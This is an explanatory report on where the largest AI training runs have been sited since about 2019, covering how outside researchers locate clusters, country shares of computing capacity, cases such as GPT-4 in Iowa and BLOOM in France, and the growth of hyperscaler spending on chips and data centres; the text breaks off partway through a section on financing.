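# Where the largest AI training runs have been sited since 2020, and what it would take to move them

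## How the site of a training run becomes known

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. For weeks or months, a large group of specialised chips processes text, images and other data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model for users, called inference, can be spread over many data centres, but the largest training runs need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in one cluster, wired together closely enough to work as one machine. Few such clusters exist, and most are in the United States. Their location matters because a government has most power over what is in its own territory, and because a developer who dislikes the local rules may be able to train elsewhere.

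Developers long kept each training run on a single site because its chips must exchange data quickly at each of the run's many steps. In each step, every chip works out how the parameters should change, using its own share of the data or its own slice of the model. The chips then pool their results so that all begin the next step from the same parameters, and chips that finish early stand idle until the slowest results arrive. Cables inside one campus carry far more data, with far less delay, than lines between cities. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of some 500 large clusters, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) warn that poor networking leaves chips underused and prolongs a run, though an owner can usually replace the network for 10 to 20% of the system's cost. More recently, some developers have spread runs over several sites, reportedly including Google for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI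 for GPT-4.5.

The clusters have grown quickly. In January 2019 the leading cluster, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 chips and needed 13 megawatts (MW) of power. In March 2025 the leading cluster was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW.

### Measuring a site and naming its owner

Chips differ so much that a count of them means little, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to the research institute's public database of AI data centres, calculates it by adding up the peak speed of all the chips at a site, in 8-bit operations per second, and dividing by 1.979 quadrillion, the speed of one Nvidia H100. The unit suits training better than inference. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the example of Nvidia's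 H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, a chip from the same period, but so much memory bandwidth that it may well serve a finished model better than an H100 does.

Electricity is the other common measure, reported either as IT power, which is what the computers draw, or as facility power, which covers the whole site, including cooling and conversion losses. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put the total IT power of the 96 sites in its database at 15.1 gigawatts (GW) and their total facility power at 19.6 GW. Companies often announce a figure without specifying which they mean, so the same site can appear a third larger in one report than in another. Sites also rank differently by power and by computing capacity. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, led the list by IT power with 1,037 MW, while Colossus 2 in Memphis led by capacity,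 with 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW.

The owner of a site, its user and the developer of a model are often different companies. Amazon owns New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses it. At Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI also recorded an earlier plan under which Oracle would lease the cluster to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Sites also change users. xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, but by June 2026 Epoch AI listed Anthropic as the site's user. Anyone who used the 2026 list to infer which model was trained there would name the wrong company's model.

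### How outsiders find a site

Often the company announces the site. Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, published the campus's power capacity and number of chips in an impact report for 2024, and Musk has posted several times about the two Colossus sites. Research papers are another source, and *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the 500-cluster dataset by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, lists them first among its sources. Papers with a section on energy use are especially helpful. A run's carbon emissions depend on the local electricity grid, so authors who report emissions usually have to indicate, at least roughly, where the run took place.

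Companies also need permits from local government to build in the United States, and many counties and states put the documents online. The air permit is the most useful. Data centres need one because almost all of them keep diesel generators for emergencies, and the application lists the number of generators and the size of each. Operators have often bought enough generators to carry the full load, so the generators' total capacity is a fair guide to how much power the site can draw, though Epoch AI finds that this is less and less true of the largest sites.

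Satellite images show details missing from the paperwork. Epoch AI's analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the hardest to hide, because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which equipment outside the building has to remove. The analysts also combine images with other sources. After a *New York Times* report of Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they matched a known Amazon site in Indiana.

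### One estimate, step by step

Epoch AI already had Abilene in an older database. Free, low-resolution images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 gave approximate dates for land clearing and for the completion of each roof. A sharper commercial image then showed rows of rectangular units beside the buildings, each with 24 fans, which the analysts identified as air-cooled chillers. A statistical model, which they had fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the number of fans into the heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

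IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of facility power to IT power, and Epoch AI assumes a peak value of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. At Abilene, the analysts could compare this estimate with direct reports of power and a calculation based on the number of chips. Their six figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and they settled on 147 MW.

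The number of chips can be estimated from the power. Dividing 147 MW by 1.4 gives about 105 MW of IT power per building. The Nvidia Blackwell chips draw about 1,200 watts each, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, the network and other equipment, which gives roughly 50,000 chips per building. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a building holds about 126,000 H100-equivalents and the campus's eight buildings hold about a million. Epoch AI's published figure in late November 2026 was 1,019,000.

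Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity seem to be roughly right in most cases, but some are badly wrong. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Elsewhere the estimates fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same values. A further check suggested that four in five estimates come within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model first gave 1.5 GW, which was implausibly high for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers.

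The estimate of a site's power is fairly reliable, but each further inference is weaker. When no document gives the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying in the preceding quarter. The identity of the user may be a guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks the name "speculative". Satellite images don't show which model the chips are working on, or whether they are training at all.

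### What stays hidden

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% range from 30 to 79%. The analysts look for the largest sites first, so the missing sites are probably mostly smaller ones, which matter less for the biggest training runs. But they may have missed some large ones. Amazon's standard buildings, for instance, can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside, which makes them harder to identify.

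The database leaves out nearly everything that opened before 2024. For earlier years, the main public record is a dataset by Pilz and colleagues, which they think captures 10 to 20% of all capacity. They found 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself, and none of Apple's. Google has little reason to publicize machines it does not sell, so a history of training sites based on public sources will understate its role.

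Training sites in China are harder still to identify. Pilz and colleagues publish Chinese clusters without names or links and round their specifications to one significant figure, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later lost the cited material or began to serve malware. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who charted Epoch AI's data, treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds. A few Chinese sites are now named. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page relies almost entirely on overhead images of a campus in Inner Mongolia. The analysts judged one building to be running because its fans left streaks of colour in the image and cars were parked outside, and they dated another from a local government notice.

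Good documentation of a cluster does not prove that a given model was trained there. Pilz and colleagues checked the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025 against their data on clusters. For about half, they could name a cluster that the developer had used or could plausibly have used. Official confirmation existed for only a third. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among those with no match.

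It helps to grade the link between a model and a site separately from the evidence that the site exists. The site of a run is *stated* if the developer, or the company that owns or operates the site, has publicly linked the model to it, as with Grok 3 and Colossus. It is *inferred* if outsiders have made the link from the size, date and ownership of a cluster or from unofficial reports. For example, Pilz and colleagues presume that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on one of two of its clusters, but cannot tell which. Otherwise the site is *unknown*, as with Claude 3 Opus, even if the developer is known to use many large data centres.

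### Shares by country

Country totals are more reliable than claims about single models because an error about one site affects them less. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 70% of the computing power in their dataset at the start of 2019 and China about 20%. China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to about 15% by March 2025, when the American share was about 75%.

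The researchers are unsure that the Chinese peak was real. In so small a sample, a single machine can shift the shares. Sunway OceanLight, the Chinese supercomputer that headed their list in June 2021, supplied nearly a third of the Chinese performance in their data at the end of that year. It runs on processors that mainly do the work of ordinary computer chips, and they hesitated before counting it as an AI system. Without it, China's share would still have risen, but the peak would be roughly 30%. Better reporting from China probably doesn't explain the remaining rise, since their coverage there stayed between 12 and 14% from 2020 to 2022, measured against an estimate by the market research firm IDC. They had no similar estimate for the United States, where the cloud companies were publishing little about their clusters, so some of the Chinese gain may be due to uncounted American capacity.

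A later count based on customs records gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page summarises the October 2026 analysis, which found that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, according to a Taiwanese news report on the analysis (何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). According to the same report, the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and China had 18% of the world's chips by number, many of them weaker models. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate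 of the American share still looks reliable, since the customs records and the list of known clusters have little in common and both put it near three quarters.

These shares are by location, and shares by the developer's nationality can look quite different because companies rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million are in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. Out of a world total of 20 million, that gives China about 9% by location and 14% by use. The ranges are very wide (600,000 to 1.8 million for the rented chips alone), and ChinaTalk doubts that the rented chips are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over such distances. That objection seems weak, because the delay that slows a run is the one between chips, and the chips in a Malaysian cluster are next to each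 other. Distance would matter only if the rented chips were scattered in small lots over many sites.

Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the computation that went into notable models by the developer's country rather than by the location of the training run. On that measure the United States and China have almost all of it. Malaysia does not appear, although a campus in Johor ranked fifth in the world by IT power in late November 2026. The United Arab Emirates would not appear either, even after the Emirati company G42 completes the large site it is building there for OpenAI. A model that OpenAI trained at that site would add to the Emirati share by location and to the American share by developer. If a developer moved its runs abroad to escape a rule at home, the move would therefore show up in a count by location but not in a count by developer.

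## 2019 to 2022: training in data centres the cloud companies already had

The first very large training runs needed so little electricity that they fitted into existing data centres. In October 2020 Google trained Switch Transformer, a language model with 1.5 trillion parameters, on 1,024 of its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) reports a measured average draw of 245 watts per chip, including its share of memory, network and host computer. With cooling, the whole run drew about 0.28 MW. Google used 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019, an average of about 1,400 MW. Even GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needed only about 3.6 MW, assuming that it ran on 10,000 chips. A cloud company could supply that much power at almost any of its campuses, so in practice the choice of site depended on which campuses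 had the right chips.

### The runs with a known site

Most of the evidence for these years comes from papers on carbon emissions. Emissions depend on the local grid, so Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, recorded where each run took place. They list T5, a text model with 11 billion parameters, in Taiwan, the chatbot Meena and Switch Transformer in Georgia, and the translation model GShard-600B in North Carolina. Google's runs from this period are easier to locate than anyone else's, although the company publishes little about its clusters.

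The entry placing T5 in Taiwan conflicts with an appendix to the same paper, which loosely places all of Google's large models in Georgia. The detailed list is more credible because it gives T5's data centre a carbon intensity of 0.545 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in September 2019, against 0.415 for Georgia three months later, and a different figure for cooling overhead. So Google trained one of its leading models of 2019 in Asia, presumably because it had suitable chips free there.

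In 2021 Patterson and colleagues also wrote that Google was installing many of its new TPU v4 chips in Oklahoma, where wind power is plentiful. Google trained GLaM, a language model with 1.2 trillion parameters, in the Oklahoma data centre, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). The run took place in August and September 2021 and used 1,024 chips (*GLaM*, 2021).

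Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was very probably trained at Google's data centre in Georgia. Dividing a run's emissions by its energy use gives its carbon intensity, which differs between data centres and can therefore help identify an unnamed site. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) lists 330 grams per kilowatt-hour for Gopher. Patterson and colleagues give the same figure for the Georgia data centre in October 2020, after allowing for clean energy that Google had bought on the same grid. The dates also fit, since DeepMind assembled Gopher's training text in November 2020, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The PUE, a measure of energy overhead, differs slightly (1.08 for Gopher and 1.10 for Georgia), but a change of season could explain that.

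The carbon intensity reported for a training run often doesn't reveal where it took place. *LLaMA* (2023) uses the US average for every model it compares, including Meta's own, which makes the comparison fair but removes any information about the site. Patterson and colleagues also used the average for GPT-3 because they had no figure for Microsoft's data centre. For Google's chatbot model LaMDA, *LaMDA* (2022) reports only 56 grams per kilowatt-hour, which makes Georgia unlikely but doesn't identify another site.

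The table marks each site as stated, inferred or unknown, using the grades of evidence introduced earlier. The V100 and A100 are the two generations of Nvidia chip that came before the H100.

| Model | Developer | Time of run | Chips | Site | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | Sept 2019 | 512 TPU v3 | Taiwan | Stated |
| Meena | Google | Dec 2019 | 1,024 TPU v3 | Georgia | Stated |
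| GShard-600B | Google | April 2020 | 1,024 TPU v3 | North Carolina | Stated |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | Probably 10,000 V100 | A Microsoft data centre | Unknown |
| Switch Transformer | Google | Oct 2020 | 1,024 TPU v3 | Georgia | Stated |
| Gopher | DeepMind | From late 2020 | TPU v3 | Georgia | Inferred from carbon figure |
| GLaM | Google | Aug–Sept 2021 | 1,024 TPU v4 | Oklahoma | Stated |
| LaMDA | Google | By Jan 2022 | 1,024 TPU v3 | – | Unknown |
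| OPT-175B | Meta | By 2022 | 992 A100 | – | Unknown |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | By 2022 | About 25,000 A100 | Microsoft, Cumming, Iowa | Inferred |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2022 | Undisclosed | Microsoft, Iowa | Stated for the state, inferred for the campus |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 2022 | 384 A100 | Jean Zay, Orsay, France | Stated |

### How GPT-4 came to Iowa

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and agreed to supply the computing power for its models. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, the chips Nvidia sells for AI, and more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores. Microsoft declined to say where it was. *Carbontracker* (2020) reports that the GPT-3 paper mentions only a cluster provided by Microsoft. Even Patterson and colleagues, who had help from OpenAI and Microsoft, took their figure of 10,000 chips from an Nvidia press release.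 They noted that 1,000 chips running ten times as long would have caused the same emissions.

Microsoft kept the location secret for three years, until its president, Brad Smith, disclosed in May 2023 that the company had built a supercomputing data centre in Iowa so that OpenAI could train GPT-4. He said engineers in California had made the model, "but it was really made in Iowa". That September, Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* placed the work in West Des Moines, a city of about 70,000 people.

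Outsiders have had to work out which campus it was. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Project Osmium* describes a site at Cumming, a town in the same area. It cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for the claim that one building there held about 25,000 A100 chips, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. Satellite images show the land being cleared in December 2018 and the first building in operation by January 2021. The second building opened only in mid-2023, after the release of GPT-4, so if OpenAI trained GPT-4 at Cumming, it must have used the first. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, later said that the GPT-4 machine had arrived in 2022. That date is consistent with the first building at Cumming, but Microsoft had other campuses nearby.

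It is less clear where GPT-3 was trained. Katie Mayer, who managed OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, said the companies' joint work on supercomputing originated in Iowa, so the 2020 machine may have been there too. If so, it would have been on one of the older campuses, since the first building at Cumming was probably finished too late.

Microsoft opened its first data centre in West Des Moines in 2012 and had added two more campuses before it named the city as the home of OpenAI's machine. The company says it chose the city for its land, skilled workforce, large fibre network, and reliable, partly renewable electricity. The climate also helped, because outside air can cool the servers for most of the year, and the company draws water for cooling only when the temperature passes about 29°C.

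West Des Moines mainly offered Microsoft infrastructure. The city did about $182 million of work on streets and utilities, initially to serve the data centres, and expects to recover the cost from Microsoft's property taxes. Steve Gaer, who was mayor when Microsoft arrived, said the city's willingness to build had attracted the company. The work opened about 4,500 acres for other development. Microsoft also paid for a water tower. On this evidence, the city was spending Microsoft's future taxes on things the company needed, rather than exempting it from tax.

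All of these are reasons for putting an ordinary cloud data centre in Iowa in 2012, and Microsoft listed them in a promotional article. There is no sign that anyone compared Iowa with other states as a place to train AI. Workers were already clearing the land at Cumming before Microsoft and OpenAI became partners, and Microsoft says that the buildings to house a supercomputer in Iowa were in place at the time. OpenAI ended up in Iowa because it had chosen Microsoft as its partner.

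Using existing campuses mainly saved time. At Cumming, about two years passed between the start of land clearing and the first working building. Microsoft announced OpenAI's first machine less than a year after the two companies signed their agreement, which would hardly have been possible on undeveloped land. The existing campuses also had enough space and power. A cluster of 25,000 A100s draws roughly 20 MW with its servers and network, and Epoch AI estimates the IT power of the first Cumming building at 48 MW.

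Experience was another reason to use existing data centres. Microsoft was already building similar, smaller systems for its own teams, and Nidhi Chappell, its head of product for AI computing, said that OpenAI's clusters were larger than any the chip and network equipment suppliers had tested. Staff added chips in stages and monitored the cooling, backup power and network, which engineers can do more safely in a working data centre than on a new site. The hardware began to reach the second-hand market in October 2026, when 19,200 A100 chips appeared on eBay. A Microsoft network card in the parts list and the seller's warehouse in Minnesota suggest that the chips may have come from Iowa.

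### BLOOM, on a public machine

BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers from many countries, had no cloud company backing it. In 2022 it trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on Jean Zay, a supercomputer at Orsay, near Paris. GENCI, the French agency that buys computers for research, owns the machine, and the national research centre CNRS operates it through its computing institute, IDRIS. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the run used 384 A100 chips in 48 servers, plus four spare servers in case of hardware failures, and took about three and a half months.

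BigScience received computing time instead of money. The French state paid for the machine, Jean Zay, and the project had sole use of 52 of its servers for 18 weeks, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). Excluding the four spare servers, that comes to 1,161,216 chip-hours. The 52 servers held 416 chips, and *LeBenchmark 2.0* (2023) gives the same number as the total of A100s on Jean Zay in January 2023. France had in effect lent one project all the newest chips on its main public AI machine for more than four months.

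In 2022 that was enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. The researchers estimated that their allocation would provide about 23% more computation than GPT-3 had used. They had a small fraction of the number of chips OpenAI used, but their chips were newer and ran for longer. They trained in France because the grant gave them a large block of chips there, much as OpenAI trained in Iowa because Microsoft, its partner, provided chips there.

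Public supercomputers did not keep up with the companies' clusters. Jean Zay gained 1,456 H100 chips in 2024, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), and training Lucie, a French model with 7 billion parameters, took about 5% of those chips' annual capacity. Researchers in other fields, including astronomy, also need the machine. *Square Kilometre Array Science Data Challenge 3a* (2025), which reports astronomy work done on Jean Zay, gives its total as 3,704 GPUs. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had more than 50 times as many. A country can still attract a research model with a grant of computing time this size, but it is now too small to matter much to a company training frontier models.

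### Distance from researchers and users

OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco were about 2,500 km from Iowa, and DeepMind's in London were almost 6,800 km from Georgia. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds between San Francisco and Iowa and 68 between London and Georgia. Cables take detours, which might raise the figures to 40 and 100. Delays this long would severely slow a run if the chips had to exchange results over the same distance at every step, but they don't exchange those results with the researcher. A researcher typing commands can notice a delay of a tenth of a second, but it doesn't matter to a job that runs for weeks.

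Researchers mostly send code and settings to the data centre, and mostly get back a log of the model's error at each step, the speed of the chips, and warnings of faults. If the error jumps, the team can intervene from anywhere. When the error jumped during the training of *GLaM*, Google's researchers restarted the run from an earlier saved copy.

The largest items to transfer are the training text, the saved copies and the finished model. Their sizes can be calculated from published figures. GPT-3's training text was about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Scaling Language Models* puts a token of web text at a little over four bytes. The same paper reports that Gopher's complete working state (its parameters plus the running totals that the training method keeps for each of them) takes up 2.5 tebibytes. The times below assume a 10-gigabit-per-second line, which is modest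 for a large company.

| What moves | Size | Time on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | A few megabytes | Well under a second |
| Training text for GPT-3 | About 1.3 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| Web text for GLaM before filtering (7 trillion tokens) | About 30 terabytes | 7 hours |
| One full saved copy of Gopher | 2.5 tebibytes | 37 minutes |
| Finished parameters of GPT-3, at two bytes each | 350 gigabytes | 5 minutes |

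Much of this data doesn't need to pass through the researchers' office. The text can go straight from the web to the data centre, and the saved copies can stay in storage beside the chips. Traffic inside the cluster is much heavier. Each of BLOOM's 48 servers had 400 gigabits a second of network capacity for the constant exchange between servers, 40 times the capacity of the line in the table.

Developers' behaviour is consistent with the arithmetic. No company in the table of runs is known to have trained a model near its head office. After reading an early draft of Patterson and colleagues' 2021 paper, some other Google staff moved the training of a large language model to a data centre with cleaner electricity. The paper records no order to move and no price penalty, which suggests that moving took little money or effort. But both data centres were in Google's network and had suitable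 chips. A developer without a second cluster could not have moved its training this way, and this soon mattered a great deal because chips became scarce.

Serving users is a stronger reason to care about distance, but it applies only after training. Patterson and colleagues point out that a product used around the world needs computers near its users, whereas a company can confine training to a few places. By early 2023 Microsoft had chips for inference across its cloud, which spanned more than 60 regions. The finished model is sent to each region as a file. A developer can therefore train in one country and serve customers in another, so a large local market gives a government little influence over where training takes place.

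The people who build and repair the machines do have to live nearby. BLOOM's operators kept one server in thirteen idle as a spare, and someone has to replace the parts that fail. In 2023 Microsoft had about 300 full-time staff at its Iowa data centres and expected the number to double, while construction there supported more than 800 jobs. Since 2018 the company has worked with local colleges to train technicians. One student, Geormain James-Turner, began classes in Des Moines in early 2022 with no background in technology and was working in a Microsoft data centre by December.

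Data centres therefore do need technicians, but a company can meet that need within a year or so near any town with a college. This rules out some remote places but doesn't explain a choice between Iowa, Georgia and Oklahoma. Electricians and building workers are harder to find at short notice, and their scarcity became a more serious limit once companies started building sites many times larger. Distance to researchers had almost no influence on siting in these years, and the size of the run doesn't change that. A developer can train in another state or country without moving its research staff, so any estimate of what it would take to move training should include almost no cost for relocating them.

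## 2022 to 2024: who had the chips and the money

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months far more companies wanted to train large models than could get the chips. Most wanted Nvidia's new H100. Nvidia designs the chip, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it and packages it, joining the processor to stacks of very fast memory. TSMC could expand packaging only slowly, so many buyers waited months for delivery in 2023. Even so, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing even faster in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Packaging and memory were still the bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

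Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to a data centre that was not ready. This policy favoured buyers with finished buildings and enough electricity, who in 2023 were mostly the cloud companies. Nvidia's disclosures, compiled by Epoch AI, show that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. The chips therefore tended to go where the cloud companies already had campuses.

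### Developers who rent

A developer without data centres had to find a company that would share its chips. OpenAI already had Microsoft, which invested in it again in January 2023. Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic that year. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that the two companies still supplied most of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together.

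| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Google, Amazon |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Itself |

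OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years. It used about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats these figures as IT power. The 2023 figure is about four times the estimated capacity of Microsoft's first building at Cumming, Iowa, and it covered inference as well as training. OpenAI's computing could still fit into a handful of buildings at that point, and Microsoft, as the landlord, presumably had most of the say over which ones.

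A second chip supplier gives a developer more sites to choose from. Amazon and Google each supply Anthropic with chips of their own design, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU. Engineers have to tune a model's code separately for each kind of chip, so moving a run from an Amazon site to a Google site would require engineering time as well as spare chips.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

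The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI could measure in early 2024, and 71% by the end of 2025. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but misses some owners. It starts in 2024 because data on Google's TPUs only go back to 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these are TPUs, so Google depended much less than its rivals on Nvidia's allocation of chips.

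American companies can build abroad, so ownership doesn't determine location. But based on the Epoch AI customs data described earlier, only 18% of capacity is outside the United States and China. If the hyperscalers owned all of that 18% and nothing in China, 53 of their 71 percentage points, or about three quarters of their capacity, would still be in the United States.

The true proportion is probably higher, because other companies own some of the chips in that 18%. Projects supported by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and companies rather than states seem to own most of them. The calculation is rough, since the ownership estimate stops at the end of 2025 and the customs data run into 2026. Still, a developer who rented from a hyperscaler and had no preference about location would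 most likely have trained in the United States.

The largest owners outside the five are cloud companies that specialise in AI. The biggest of these, CoreWeave, has about 850 MW of active capacity, also by Epoch AI's count. US export controls barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, and by the end of 2025 those companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

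### Falcon and Jais

Two families of models from the United Arab Emirates show where a rich buyer without a large cluster at home went for chips in 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, trained the Falcon models on A100 chips rented from Amazon. Almazrouei reports in *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model* that Falcon-40B used up to 384 chips, the same number that BigScience used for BLOOM. TII was by then training its next model on 3,136 chips, and it eventually used up to 4,096 for the 180-billion-parameter Falcon-180B, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

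TII's researchers write that they chose a cloud service over a dedicated supercomputer because it was cheaper. They also planned to enlarge the cluster during training, and wrote software that could resume a run from a saved copy on a different number of chips. A national machine such as Jean Zay, with its few hundred A100s, could not have grown this way.

None of these accounts names the country where the chips were. The researchers found that all the chips in a run had to share one central layer of network switches, so the run must have been in a single data centre. A later Amazon press release mentions only "AWS infrastructure", meaning Amazon's cloud. Most of Amazon's capacity is in the United States, but it also rents out chips in Europe and Asia, so Falcon's site counts as unknown. The record does show that Emirati money went to an American owner of American-designed chips.

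The evidence for Jais, a family of Arabic and English models, is much better. Emirati researchers developed it with Cerebras, a Californian company that makes AI chips the size of a dinner plate. Cerebras and G42, the Abu Dhabi technology company, built a series of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy. Cerebras operates the first under US law in a commercial data centre in Santa Clara, California. It reportedly cost more than $100 million (SiliconANGLE, *Cerebras Systems debuts powerful Condor Galaxy supercomputer to rival Nvidia*, 2023).

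The final training run used 16 of the machine's systems, according to *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023). The developers later trained a model with 70 billion parameters on up to 64 systems in the first two Condor Galaxy machines, according to *Jais 2* (2026). A company announcement on TechPowerUp places both machines, and therefore these runs, in California.

A run on 16 systems would have fitted into a data centre in almost any country, including the Emirates, so electricity and land can't explain the choice of California. The likelier reason is that Cerebras has its headquarters and engineers nearby. The exact site within the United States seems to have mattered little. SiliconANGLE reported plans for further machines in Austin, Texas; Asheville, North Carolina; and overseas, but the second machine went to California and Cerebras (2024) announced the third for Dallas.

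G42 could pay for computing power on this scale, but it spent the money on a machine under American jurisdiction. There is no sign that either Emirati developer was avoiding a rule in the UAE.

### How the spending grew

Few companies could afford to buy as many chips as the hyperscalers did. The figures in the table are approximate because annual totals vary with the accounting method and the financial year. The 2025 figure is calculated from IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). The 2024 and 2023 figures are worked back from it using growth rates from Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) and Epoch AI.

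| Year | Capital spending of the five hyperscalers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $150–160 billion | Worked back from 2024, at 70% growth a year |
| 2024 | About $260–275 billion | Worked back from 2025, at 60–70% growth |
| 2025 | About $440 billion | Implied by a forecast from December 2025 |
| 2026 | About $690–750 billion | Forecasts from June and July 2026 |

Between January and July 2026, analysts raised their forecasts of AI spending for the year from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). In the first quarter, American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of GDP, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

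For years the hyperscalers paid for their data centres with cash from their other businesses, but that is ending. Their capital spending has grown by about 70% a year since the release of GPT-4, while their operating cash flow has grown by 23%. Epoch AI projected that capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though the date shifts by a quarter or so depending on the method. On these trends, Oracle had already reached that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. The comparison leaves out most of the cost of new leases, which commit a company to years of payments but require little cash at signing.

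The companies are making up the difference by borrowing and selling shares. By early June 2026 the five had raised $255 billion this way during the year, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). FactSet (2026) also describes a turn to large leases. All five remain profitable, but their accounts spread the cost of a chip over several years, so a company can report a good profit while it is short of cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

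### Debt and leases for developers without sites

In November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that others have raised for the project. Most of it pays for chips, which cost far more than the buildings around them.

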